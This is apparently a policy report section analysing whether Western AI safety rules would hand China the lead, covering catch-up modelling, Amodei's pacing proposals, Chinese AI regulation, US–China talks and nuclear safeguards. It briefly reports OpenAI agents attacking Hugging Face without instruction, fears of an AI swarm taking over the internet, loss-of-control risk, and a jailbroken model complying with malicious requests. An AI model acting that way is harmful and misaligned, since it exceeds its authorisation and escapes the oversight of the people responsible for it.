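- *δ* is the diffusion rate, the fraction of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader.

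The follower advances at *a* + *δG*. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed. Its own research closes the same amount every month, but diffusion closes a fixed share of what remains, so the follower slows down as it gets closer and has less to learn. After *t* months the gap is

(*G* + *a*/*δ*)e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time, the number of months the follower needs to draw level:

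*T\** = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *u*), where *u* = *δG*/*a*.

The ratio *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Before the halt, a follower that was keeping pace would have covered the gap in *G*/(*a* + *δG*) months, which is the raw lead. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves

(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

If nothing diffuses from the leader to the follower, the ratio is 1, and a six-month lead lasts six months after the leader halts. The lead lasts longer the more the follower depends on the leader.

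If the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12, the ratio is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies *u*/(1 + *u*), or about 80 per cent, of the follower's progress. Six months into the halt, the follower has closed only 69 per cent of the gap, although a simple calculation would put it level with the leader by then. It needs another six months to close the rest.

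These inputs are assumptions. Gan takes the 12 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that arrived at it by judgement. Gan then derives the 80 per cent from the 12 months rather than measuring how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. With the same catch-up time, the share would be 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead. The evidence on copying and shared research suggests that the true share is large, but it is as consistent with 40 per cent as with 80. In a fuller version of the model, Gan finds that a six-month lead and a share of 41 per cent give a catch-up time of only 7.6 months.

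### How slowly a leader can go

Suppose the leader slows to a speed *ν* without stopping. The gap then moves towards (*ν* − *a*)/*δ*. The follower never overtakes if *ν* is at least *a*, but eventually does if *ν* is smaller, unless the leader finishes first. Gan calls *ν* = *a* the overtaking threshold.

In the worked case, *a* is about a fifth of both countries' original speed, so the leader could slow to about a fifth of that speed and still stay ahead. A rule that slowed the leader by 5 per cent would shrink the gap by 6 per cent, after which the gap would hold steady. Without diffusion, the same rule would eliminate the lead in ten years. If the leader slowed to half speed, the gap would settle at 37 per cent of its original size, and the catch-up time would be less than seven months.

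In this model, both countries advance at the same speed once the gap between them is stable. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too, even without China's agreement, because Chinese developers would have less new work to learn from. If most Chinese progress does come from abroad, Western domestic rules constrain Chinese AI more than the objection implies. The effect would be small if Chinese developers could do well on their own.

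In Gan's fuller model, compute doubles every six months and AI speeds up research. The leader normally spends half its compute on making models more capable, and can cut that share to about 0.86 per cent before the follower threatens to overtake. If the leader cuts it to 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes in about 20 months. But Gan fixes the follower's programme in advance. A Chinese government that saw an opportunity might put more money and chips into research, which would raise *a* and therefore the speed the leader must maintain.

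### When caution raises global risk

Gan also estimates how domestic rules would change the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The scenario runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. The AI Futures Project's worked example gives that stretch a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, before counting any danger from a follower. These are the results when the follower races:

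| What the leader does | Catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger from both | Catastrophe if both countries run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of its compute on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Slows whenever risk reaches a monthly ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 97% |

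The ceiling and the restriction to older models both make the leader safer when it has no foreign rival, reducing its risk from 75 per cent to 65 and 68 per cent respectively. But when a rival is racing, both rules make the world more dangerous in the first column. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most capable, which gives the follower time to catch up. Two countries are then running very dangerous systems where there might have been only one.

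That is a warning about the timing of rules, but it depends on a strong assumption. In the first column, whichever country finishes first somehow ends the danger in the other, perhaps by intervening against it. Without that assumption, the ceiling is no worse than racing and the restriction to older models is slightly better, but pausing alone barely helps. So the model's best argument for a unilateral pause and its best argument against a risk ceiling both depend on the winner having the decisive power that premise 4 attributes to it.

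Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. The ranking of the rules is more informative than the percentages, but even the ranking changes with the assumption about how the race ends.

### Security rules that protect the lead

Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. IFP says well-resourced states can already steal the parameters of American models and the developers cannot prevent it. A successful theft would give Chinese developers the result of months of American work in a day. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased parameters, and Alexander calls it the strictest AI cybersecurity law in force. In Gan's model, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, which suggests what stronger protection could be worth.

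Good security is expensive, though not by the industry's standards. IFP cites RAND estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a small, highly secure data centre to run models, and $277 million to $345 million for a full-scale one. The delay it causes may matter more. If a theft would wipe out a developer's eight-month lead, security measures that delay the developer by six weeks would need to lower the chance of theft by about 17 percentage points to save as much lead, on average, as they lose.

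A duty to describe security measures is much weaker than a duty to adopt them, and no security rule stops Chinese researchers from reading published papers. But anyone who thinks a few months' lead over China is vital has a strong reason to support security mandates. Alexander makes a similar point about location checks on chips. Safety advocates want these checks for monitoring a future agreement, and they would also hinder smuggling. He concludes that it is too early to say whether safety regulation would shorten or lengthen the American lead.

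### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

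He proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other developers did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. They would need government help to do this because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which is the only step that depends on China.

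Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing could provide the time without giving up America's lead. Even on Gan's generous assumptions, a complete halt of one year would use up the whole lead, but a slowdown might preserve some of it. Using the constants from the worked case, a leader at half speed would take two years to make one year's progress and would keep about 40 per cent of its original gap. This would provide the extra year but leave the country with much less room for error afterwards.

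Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed on 30 November with five principles for a law on frontier developers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* set them out.

- Developers would assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
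- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit companies, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable new model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except through safety work.
- Regulators could stop the training or use of models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

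The United States could adopt all five principles without China. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants them alongside chip export controls and limits on China's remote use of data centres. It also reports that he proposes no values for the capability thresholds, without which nobody can say how much of its lead the United States would lose by adopting the fifth principle.

How long the waiting period delays research depends on how much of the research AI is doing. If a new model would make research a fifth faster than the old one, work that takes 90 days with the old model would take 75 with the new, so the wait sets research back 15 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the wait sets it back 45 days. The rule therefore causes the longest delay when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei thinks the rule is most necessary. The rule also resembles the restriction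 to older models that raises global risk in Gan's first column, although Gan did not test Amodei's version.

Anthropic is trying a self-imposed 14-day version of the wait. According to Mynavi News, it has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei still rejects a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first.

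### The AI Futures Project's plan

The AI Futures Project published its plan for pacing frontier AI development in the United States in August 2026. As Gan describes it, outside assessors would estimate the risk each company was running and the government would cap it. The group judges that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent. The United States could do it alone, relying on a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year.

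Gan models this scheme as a 12-month pause at the start of the dangerous period. But a cap on risk seems closer to the monthly ceiling, which does worst in the model when a rival is racing. So whether the plan would make the world safer could depend on when the cap took effect. A cap that held developers back early would leave time for safety research while the rival was still some way behind.

The group's longer-term proposal, Plan A, depends on China's cooperation throughout. Gan cites the version by Larsen and colleagues (2026), in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. None of the estimated unilateral leads is close to five years, so the domestic plan could at most provide time to negotiate such a pause.

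### IFP's recommendations

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government in a letter to prepare to slow automated AI research. In response, IFP wants the government to decide in advance which research activities would be too dangerous, and to move people and chips away from them if companies cross a threshold. Those people and chips could instead work on safety or on putting existing AI to use. IFP does not recommend slowing down now, and it argues that its plan would not have to slow innovation overall.

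Most of its 23 recommendations are for the United States to carry out alone. They include incident-reporting laws, a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and more electricity. Stronger controls on chipmaking equipment would need allies' help, or American measures that apply to them. Only the proposal to draw up risk guidelines through the official US–China dialogue needs Beijing's participation. A proposal for cooperation among national AI institutes could include China's.

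IFP's answer to the objection is to lengthen the lead before anyone uses it. It says tighter chip controls could add several months, and cites an industry estimate that stopping adversarial distillation would add about seven. It thinks the lead might exceed two years in the best case. Adding seven months to the current eight gives only 15, so chip controls would have to add more than nine months to reach that figure. American companies also benefit from a high estimate of how much distillation reduces their lead.

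The same plan could make China less willing to bargain, since it combines new restrictions with an invitation to cooperate. IFP argues that a larger lead would give Washington leverage. But it also expects advanced capabilities to spread widely eventually, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level. On that view, a lead is valuable mainly because it gives America time to prepare.

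### Would a Chinese lead be decisive?

Anthropic's *2028* supports premise 4, arguing that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. The Decoder notes that Amodei reckons with fully autonomous drone armies in another essay, from June 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump put the premise most simply when he rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

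A lead of some months would become lasting domination only if several things happened in turn. AI would have to speed up its own development so much that the gap grew faster than copying could close it. The leading state would have to turn its better models into military or economic power before its rival caught up. It would then have to use that power to overcome a nuclear-armed opponent, and afterwards stop everyone else from developing the same technology.

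There is some evidence for the first step. Anthropic's tests show its Mythos models exceeding the earlier trend, although IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks had shown no recent acceleration by August 2026. The later steps are much more speculative. IFP expects Chinese organisations to have widespread access to a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, about eight months after Anthropic announced it. There is no public sign that those eight months gave Washington any lasting power over Beijing. Mythos may not be powerful enough to do that, but the people who expect the next model to be decisive have not yet explained how it would be.

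The early nuclear age also suggests caution about the value of a lead. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it could not prevent the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. AI might be different if it could disable an enemy's nuclear forces without warning, but nobody has shown that it can. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* treats the idea that the first country to reach AGI wins as a narrative that has taken hold among American policymakers and think tanks. To model an agreement, Gan had to put a value on strategic control. He set it at four times the value of survival without control, and says no evidence guides the choice.

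A Chinese lead could still do serious harm without being decisive. For several months China might have better tools for breaking into foreign networks, and it could sell stronger surveillance systems to governments such as Iran's. Those are good reasons for Western countries to want the lead, but they have to be weighed against the harms that safety rules address. China can also already do some of these things without being ahead.

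### Racing and the loss of control

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that premise 4 leaves out the main drawback of racing. A country that hurries has less time to make its systems safe and gives its rival a reason to hurry too, so racing raises the chance that neither country keeps control of what it builds. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. If they are right on both points, racing is more dangerous and winning is worth less than a racing country expects.

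The objection can still hold despite this argument if an authoritarian lead is bad enough and rules reduce the danger too little. Suppose a government that races has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its lead and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that a set of rules would change these to 85 and 15 per cent. Racing then has a 72 per cent chance of ending well (0.8 × 0.9), and caution has a 72.25 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.85), even when a Chinese lead is counted as no better than a catastrophe. If a Chinese lead is half as good as an American one, caution scores 78.6 and racing 76, on a scale where an American lead without catastrophe scores 100.

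The figures are invented, but they show how strong an assumption premise 4 is. If a rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by as many percentage points as it lowers the chance of leading, someone who accepts these odds should adopt it, even if they take the most hostile view of China. By the same reasoning, they should reject a pause that gives up the lead and barely reduces the danger. In Gan's second column, a country that pauses alone gets this result.

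A lead of a few months can be decisive only if AI becomes enormously powerful very quickly, and in that case its developers would have the least time to learn how to control it. If AI spreads slowly, as Ding expects, control is easier, but being seven months ahead matters much less. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) finds a similar tension in Anthropic's strategy. The company wants to be at the front so that others will copy its safety practices. He objects that this also makes the others race faster towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's standards are too low to justify that.

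## What limits China, Russia and Iran have accepted on AI

In warning about slowing down alone, Gan assumes a rival that races. Premise 2 extends that assumption to all three states and says that they will accept no limits of their own. Taken literally, that is false of China, which had binding national rules on chatbots two years before California passed SB 53. But the objection would be much weaker only if those rules restrained the capabilities that Western governments fear, or if the three states had promised other governments more.

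### China's binding rules

China regulates AI through a "dense web of administrative rules" rather than a single AI law (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025, *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship, leads enforcement of most of these rules, usually with the police and the industry ministry.

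Chinese rules in force since March 2022 cover algorithms that recommend content, rank search results or assign work to delivery riders. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must register the algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch and assess its risks. Companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations and may not use algorithms to register fake accounts. They must also spread "positive energy", which Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* calls one of Xi's favourite euphemisms for censorship. The maximum fine is 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, so a large company has more reason to fear an order suspending its service.

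China's rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023. Companies that offer face or voice editing must prompt users to get consent from anyone whose likeness they alter, and must label the result. They must also dispel "rumours" spread with their tools and report them to the authorities. Asia Society thinks democracies could borrow some of these protections, but warns that vague terms such as "negative" content let officials choose whom to punish.

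The generative AI measures of August 2023 are the most demanding. They apply to chatbots and image generators open to the public in mainland China. A provider must obtain its training data lawfully and uphold "core socialist values". If the service could sway public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register with the CAC, a requirement that works like a licence in practice. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

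Under a technical standard, developers should test their models by writing at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subversion of state power to discrimination and leaks of personal data. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5 per cent of a separate set it ought to answer. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who work for free-speech organisations, call the system "censorship by design" because developers must also keep politically sensitive material out of the training data.

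Two later sets of rules focus more on protecting the public. Since September 2025, providers have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and social media platforms have had to check for the hidden label. The labels also help the authorities trace who made content they dislike. Since 15 July 2026, China has regulated chatbots that imitate human personalities. The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, hand the conversation to a person if a user threatened suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering a child emotional companionship. Companies evidently take the rules seriously, as the *South China Morning Post* reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised humanlike agents as the rules approached.

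### Frontier risks and military use

Chinese policy on catastrophic AI risks is mostly voluntary. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, warns that people could lose control of AI and that models could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but it carries no penalties. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for stronger monitoring of AI risks but sets no threshold at which a developer must stop. Research ethics rules from 2023 do apply inside laboratories and require experts to review certain highly autonomous systems that could affect safety or health.

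None of these rules caps a model's capability or compute, or requires a licence to train one. The generative AI measures exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so a Chinese developer could train a far more dangerous model than any it sells without the CAC's approval. The rules also do not apply to the People's Liberation Army, much as the EU's AI Act exempts military uses. Reuters reported in 2025 that the army had begun to name DeepSeek's models in its procurement notices.

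### What Chinese developers test

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, signed voluntary commitments to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour. Outsiders have found little published evidence of how well the companies have kept them. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers on safety. DeepSeek and Zhipu got a D and Alibaba a D minus, while Anthropic and OpenAI got a C plus. Two other American companies, xAI and Meta, also got a D.

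The US government's AI testing centre reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The centre is not a neutral source, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, but DeepSeek's own assessment was similar. In a *Nature* paper that month, the company rated the safety of its R1 model as moderate, and said it was much better when combined with a separate filter.

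That filter runs on DeepSeek's servers, so anyone who downloads R1's parameters gets the model without it. Chinese content rules therefore protect people who use the app in China but do very little to restrain a hacker in Moscow or Tehran.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has done some of the most detailed Chinese work on frontier risks. In July 2025 it tested Chinese and foreign models against "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which no model should cross. It found that no model had crossed a red line, but could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Western safety policies call for this kind of testing, but this was a research exercise, and no developer had to withhold a model because of it. The models tested are now more than a year old. Outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese developers do more testing than they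 publish.

### Whether China copied Western rules

China's early AI rules look mostly domestic in origin. China cannot simply have copied them, since the algorithm rules took effect more than two years before the EU's AI Act and the deepfake provisions were, according to Asia Society, the first of their kind from a major regulator. In 2020 a Chinese magazine exposed how delivery apps pushed riders into dangerous driving, and the algorithm rules later required companies to protect workers whose shifts and routes an algorithm sets. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), also attributes the rules mostly to domestic concerns.

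The evidence of copying is stronger for frontier safety. The Shanghai laboratory's framework follows much the same procedure as the safety policy Anthropic adopted in 2023. The 17 companies made their commitments seven months after a summit in Seoul where Zhipu signed similar ones alongside OpenAI and Google. Western practice probably influenced China here, but through voluntary measures that have stayed voluntary in China.

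Rules on companion chatbots are harder to classify. In October 2025, California passed a law that requires providers to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind children every three hours to take a break. China released draft rules two months later. Without the drafting records, outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese regulators had read the Californian law or were responding to the same news stories about chatbots and vulnerable users.

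Beijing also adopts some policy partly for a foreign audience. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan to win the AI race, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that called AI a "public good for the international community". Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama read it as an attempt to write the world's rules and export Chinese censorship. Asia Society had warned in 2023 that the United States would cede some regulatory leadership to China if it passed no laws of its own. If that is right, Western countries that decline to regulate lose influence over the rules other countries adopt, a loss the objection leaves out.

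### A scale of international commitments

A government can change the domestic rules that bind companies whenever it likes. It is harder to drop a promise to another government, though how much harder depends on the form of the promise.

| Form | What it asks of a government | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Nothing beyond the words | Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons (2024), UN resolutions, Trump and Xi on military AI (2026) |
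| Dialogue | Keep meeting | US–China dialogue, agreed in September 2026 |
| Notification channel | Report incidents to the other side | US–China incident channel, agreed in September 2026 |
| Politically binding pledge | Keep a specific public promise or lose face | Declarations at the summits on military AI |
| Treaty | Obey as a matter of law | Council of Europe convention on AI; no treaty yet on autonomous weapons |

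In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had said it wanted to give that decision to a machine, so both gave up little by agreeing. The statement also does not cover AI that detects an attack or recommends a response, and a leader who trusted such a system might follow its advice within minutes.

The UN General Assembly adopted two broad resolutions on AI in 2024, one drafted by the United States and one by China. Russia and Iran allowed both to pass without a vote. Neither resolution covers military AI, and General Assembly resolutions are not binding.

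China has endorsed only the first of three summit texts on military AI, a general call for responsible use issued at The Hague in 2023. It did not endorse the more specific text at Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not. Russia and Iran have endorsed none of the three texts, although the Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to the first summit.

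China, Russia and Iran have not signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States and the EU signed in 2024. The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt national security, so it would not have restricted military AI even if they had signed.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

China and the United States held their first AI talks under this arrangement in September 2026 as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington that month, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. China confirmed both in a one-page statement with few details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up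 a new AI safety channel*, 2026). It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said neither side should have illusions about their differences. If the exchange happens, American domestic testing will have given Washington something to offer.

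Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America (VOA) that the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into websites in the other country. Both governments would first need laws requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for passing those reports on, and would probably need technical staff to do it. China already requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. The United States has no general federal reporting duty for AI developers, so Washington has a practical reason to regulate if it wants the channel to work.

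McGuire, the former White House official, said the September results might be close to the most the United States and China can agree on, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim was for each country to explain how it sees the risks. The first talks took place under the trade negotiations, so a dispute over chips or tariffs could also interrupt the talks on AI.

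### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. In an interview the next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The first wording would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack, but the second would not.

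China's account is vaguer still. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. The understanding has no agreed text, so it belongs with the statements at the bottom of the scale.

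### Autonomous weapons at the UN

On 16 November, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began meeting in Geneva. The convention restricts arms such as blinding lasers, and its members met to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

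Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). It wanted to restrict the EU and non-governmental organisations, and accused the EU of politicising the talks. Talks on the final text lasted until almost 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a target of 2028. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) notes that the text leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

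Russia was one of several obstacles. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* (2026), relaying the *Guardian*, reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, while China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. Diplomats said the Russians had acted in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept. But RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) reports that in September American and Russian delegates had together removed from a draft the requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

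On this subject, then, premise 2 gets the sides wrong. China sounded more willing to accept binding rules than several Western governments did.

But China's willingness may not mean much. It abstained on 29 October when 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. In Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde sees calculated ambiguity in China's promise to support a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China also defined an unacceptable weapon narrowly, as one that is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond what humans expect. No army would want such a weapon, so China could accept a ban on it without giving anything up.

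### Russian and Iranian positions

Russia openly opposes new limits. It voted against the October resolution, along with the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. It had also voted against similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024, when the United States voted in favour. Russia argues that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, The Insider reports. That law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but it does not require a human to approve each target. New limits would also force Russia to give up weapons it is now using in a war where both sides use more autonomy every year.

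At home, Sber, Yandex and other Russian companies signed a code of AI ethics in 2021. It is voluntary and covers only civilian uses.

Iran abstained on the October resolution, then said in Geneva that it was open to a protocol. It has never joined the convention, and a protocol would not bind it unless it chose to sign up, so its diplomats can support one without committing Iran to anything. In July 2025 Iran, Russia and China also endorsed a statement by the BRICS group of countries that called for the UN to lead AI governance. All three prefer the UN to forums run by Western governments. The UN gives them a voice in the rules without obliging them to accept any.

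### Beijing's case against slowing down

Chinese official documents give several reasons for developing AI quickly. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, says all countries have an equal right to develop and use the technology. It opposes "technological monopolies" and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 treats AI as a source of growth. Its target of 90 per cent penetration by 2030 for devices and agents that use AI gives the government little reason to ask developers to wait.

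These documents present safety as something that makes development possible. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence if the brakes don't work. On that view, China should put safety measures in place and keep developing AI. Some eminent Chinese scientists want stricter limits. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. The government has not adopted his position.

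All of these statements came before Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier, and by both governments' accounts of their autumn talks, neither offered to slow down. Amodei's version would be particularly hard for Beijing to accept, because Chinese officials could easily see a slowdown that preserves the American lead as a request to stay in second place.

### Whether any of these limits slows Chinese AI

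China's domestic rules have delayed products. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, once the CAC had approved the first group of services. The delay of more than five months was roughly the length of the American lead, but Baidu could keep training better models in the meantime. Political filtering also takes engineers' time and removes some useful data, though nobody seems to have measured how much this reduces the models' capability.

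China accepts strict limits on what AI may say to its citizens, growing limits on how it may treat them, and very few on how capable it may become. Russia has tried to keep limits on autonomous weapons out of international law, and Iran has committed itself to almost nothing. A narrower version of the objection's premise 2 is therefore still largely true, namely that none of the three has accepted a binding limit on frontier capability. The United States has not accepted one either, and it has not offered China a limit that both would keep. China's refusal to slow down unilaterally is therefore poor evidence of how it would respond to such an offer.

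## What nuclear non-proliferation has achieved, and by what means

China, Russia and Iran have all accepted binding rules on a dangerous technology by joining the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which advocates of an international agreement on AI often cite as a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The treaty matters for premise 5, that no enforceable agreement can make restraint mutual. Its history also tests premise 1, because American law and pressure achieved much of the non-proliferation. The three countries joined on very different terms, since Russia and China are members with nuclear weapons and Iran promised never to have any.

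### The bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (succeeded by Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. Every other member promises not to make or acquire them, and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, those members may develop civil nuclear power with foreign help, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

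The treaty's terms are unequal. Most governments accepted them anyway, partly because the treaty also bound their neighbours and partly because many already had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. India called the terms discriminatory and never joined. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and France and China did not join until 1992.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* presents the optimists' argument that the treaty restrains its members by reducing each government's uncertainty about what the others are doing, which makes cheating riskier. This depends on inspectors being able to find out what each government is doing.

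### How safeguards work

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the fissile isotope. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations and about 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and reprocessing plants extract it. Both kinds of plant are dual-use, so the NPT does not forbid them. Instead, the IAEA tracks the nuclear material through accounting and inspections, known as safeguards.

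1. Declaration: The government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and gives it the design of each plant that handles the material.
2. Accounting: Each plant records what comes in and goes out, and its staff periodically measure what is there. The opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal the closing stock. Any difference is "material unaccounted for".
3. Inspection: Inspectors compare the records with the government's reports, count and weigh items, take samples, and check the seals and cameras that the IAEA has installed.
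4. Conclusion: The IAEA decides whether it can rule out the diversion of declared material. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's 35-nation board can find it in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA plans inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also sets a target time for inspectors to notice if that much goes missing. The target time is shorter for material that a state could turn into a weapon sooner.

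| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These goals are hard to meet at a large plant. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho could separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year at full capacity. A 1 per cent measurement error could put the plant's accounts off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody had stolen anything. Inspectors at such plants therefore depend heavily on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring.

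The IAEA's inspection system is fairly small for what it covers. In one year, its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, and the agency drew conclusions for 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

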